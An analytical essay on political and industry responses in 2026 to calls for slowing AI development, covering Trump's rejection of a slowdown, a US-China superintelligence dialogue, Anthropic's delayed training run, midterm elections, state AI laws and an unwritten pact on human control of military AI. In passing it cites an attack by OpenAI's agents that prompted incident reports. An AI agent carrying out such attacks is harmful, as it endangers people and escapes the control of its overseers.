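Trump rejected the proposed AI slowdown within two days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the campaign a conspiracy that helped China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country would lose its edge over China if it had a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted to hold companies accountable while staying ahead of China.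 Leavy (2026) thought Trump's instincts were correct, in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Amodei used the race argument too. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, and he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down. In June he had proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries. The Decoder described this proposal as Cold War logic in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

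Chinese commentators noticed that the proposal combined a slowdown with an attempt to deprive China of chips. Qi quotes experts who saw the slowdown as one more attempt to contain China, and one of them predicted that no company would actually slow down. Soviet officials had likewise thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. Qi's article appeared in Global Times, which prints what suits the Chinese government, so the experts' comments may not reflect the government's private views. Still, the attempt to deprive China of chips gives Beijing a reason to distrust the request to slow down.

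The September warning clearly produced more talk of a race, but it is much harder to find an American policy that it sped up, since Trump had opposed strict rules since his first day back in office. Some of his next steps were more cautious. Within two weeks of rejecting a slowdown, he agreed with Xi Jinping on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Its aims, as Bessent described them in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, included sharing ways to test advanced models and creating a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House also drew up an accord with AI companies that, by Amodei's account, recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

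Amodei's essay may have encouraged these agreements, but the attack by OpenAI's agents may have too, because it gave both governments a reason to want a warning channel. Two countries can also agree to report accidents to each other while still racing to develop AI.

### Delays and new models

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called a full stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but said the size of the risks depended on the choices of developers and societies. He therefore treats AI as unavoidable but thinks people can choose how fast it develops.

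Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security work, and that it fixed over 18,000 security issues. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, the heads of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

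The 14-day wait is short. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the company used no AI for two weeks, it would therefore lose about one week of progress at its present pace. It will lose less than that because it can keep using its older models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models will follow once AI begins to improve itself. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks in total.

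Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when to resume. But the company had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its share sale in October, where a false statement could have had legal consequences. This is a good reason to believe that it did move the date. Anthropic also warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its competitors, so the delay probably put it at some disadvantage.

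Meanwhile, Anthropic released a new model ten days after the September essay and two more models ten days before its shares went on sale. OpenAI released new versions of its Astra and Sol models in November, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. The restraint affected training and the models held back for safety work, but customers could still buy better AI than before. How much firms delegate to AI depends mostly on what they can buy, so these delays can have done little to slow delegation in 2026.

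Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is running two races at once. It tries to lead in AI so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but its lead also makes them hurry. If that is right, one company can push its rivals both to move faster and to show more restraint, without either effect cancelling the other.

The delays may also owe more to the events behind the warnings than to the warnings themselves. Executives at Anthropic knew how fast their models were improving and what OpenAI's agents had done. They might have moved the training date after reading the incident reports even if nobody had written an essay. But Amodei had publicly asked everyone else to slow down, and he would have found it embarrassing to do nothing himself.

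### Congress and the states

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as too divided to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident. Seven weeks later, Democrats won both houses. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and reports that voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. One new member of Congress had called for a pause in AI development during his campaign.

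These voters had not resigned themselves to AI, although the president had told them for nearly two years that the country must win a race. Their reasons are less clear, because the exit poll combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose for purely local reasons, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is not yet clear what the new majorities will do.

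States kept passing AI laws throughout. California passed a safety law for the most powerful models in September 2025, and New York's governor signed another within two weeks of Trump's order against state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the industry had asked for a veto. But Colorado gave way in May, replacing its AI law with a weaker one after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued and before any court had ruled.

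Federal pressure weakened Colorado's rule, and the December order had cited the AI race. The lawsuits gave the state a reason to retreat whether or not its leaders thought AI was inevitable. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state laws had still not produced a statute by the end of November. That month, a sponsor of the leading House bill proposed that it leave stricter state laws in place.

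### An unwritten promise about military decisions

On November 19 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed what armies may hand over to AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Chinese state media reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put the agreement in writing. During the same visit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

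Three days later Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about superintelligence. He had earlier told Trump to win the AI war, but in the essay he wrote, "We should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI."

The Shenzhen agreement deals with delegation directly, but a commander could keep to Bessent's version of it and still let software choose minor targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. If each side expects the other's software to react within seconds, an officer who waits for a person to check a target risks losing the fight. He will wait only if he believes the other side is waiting too, and because the agreement is unwritten, it gives him little reason to believe that.
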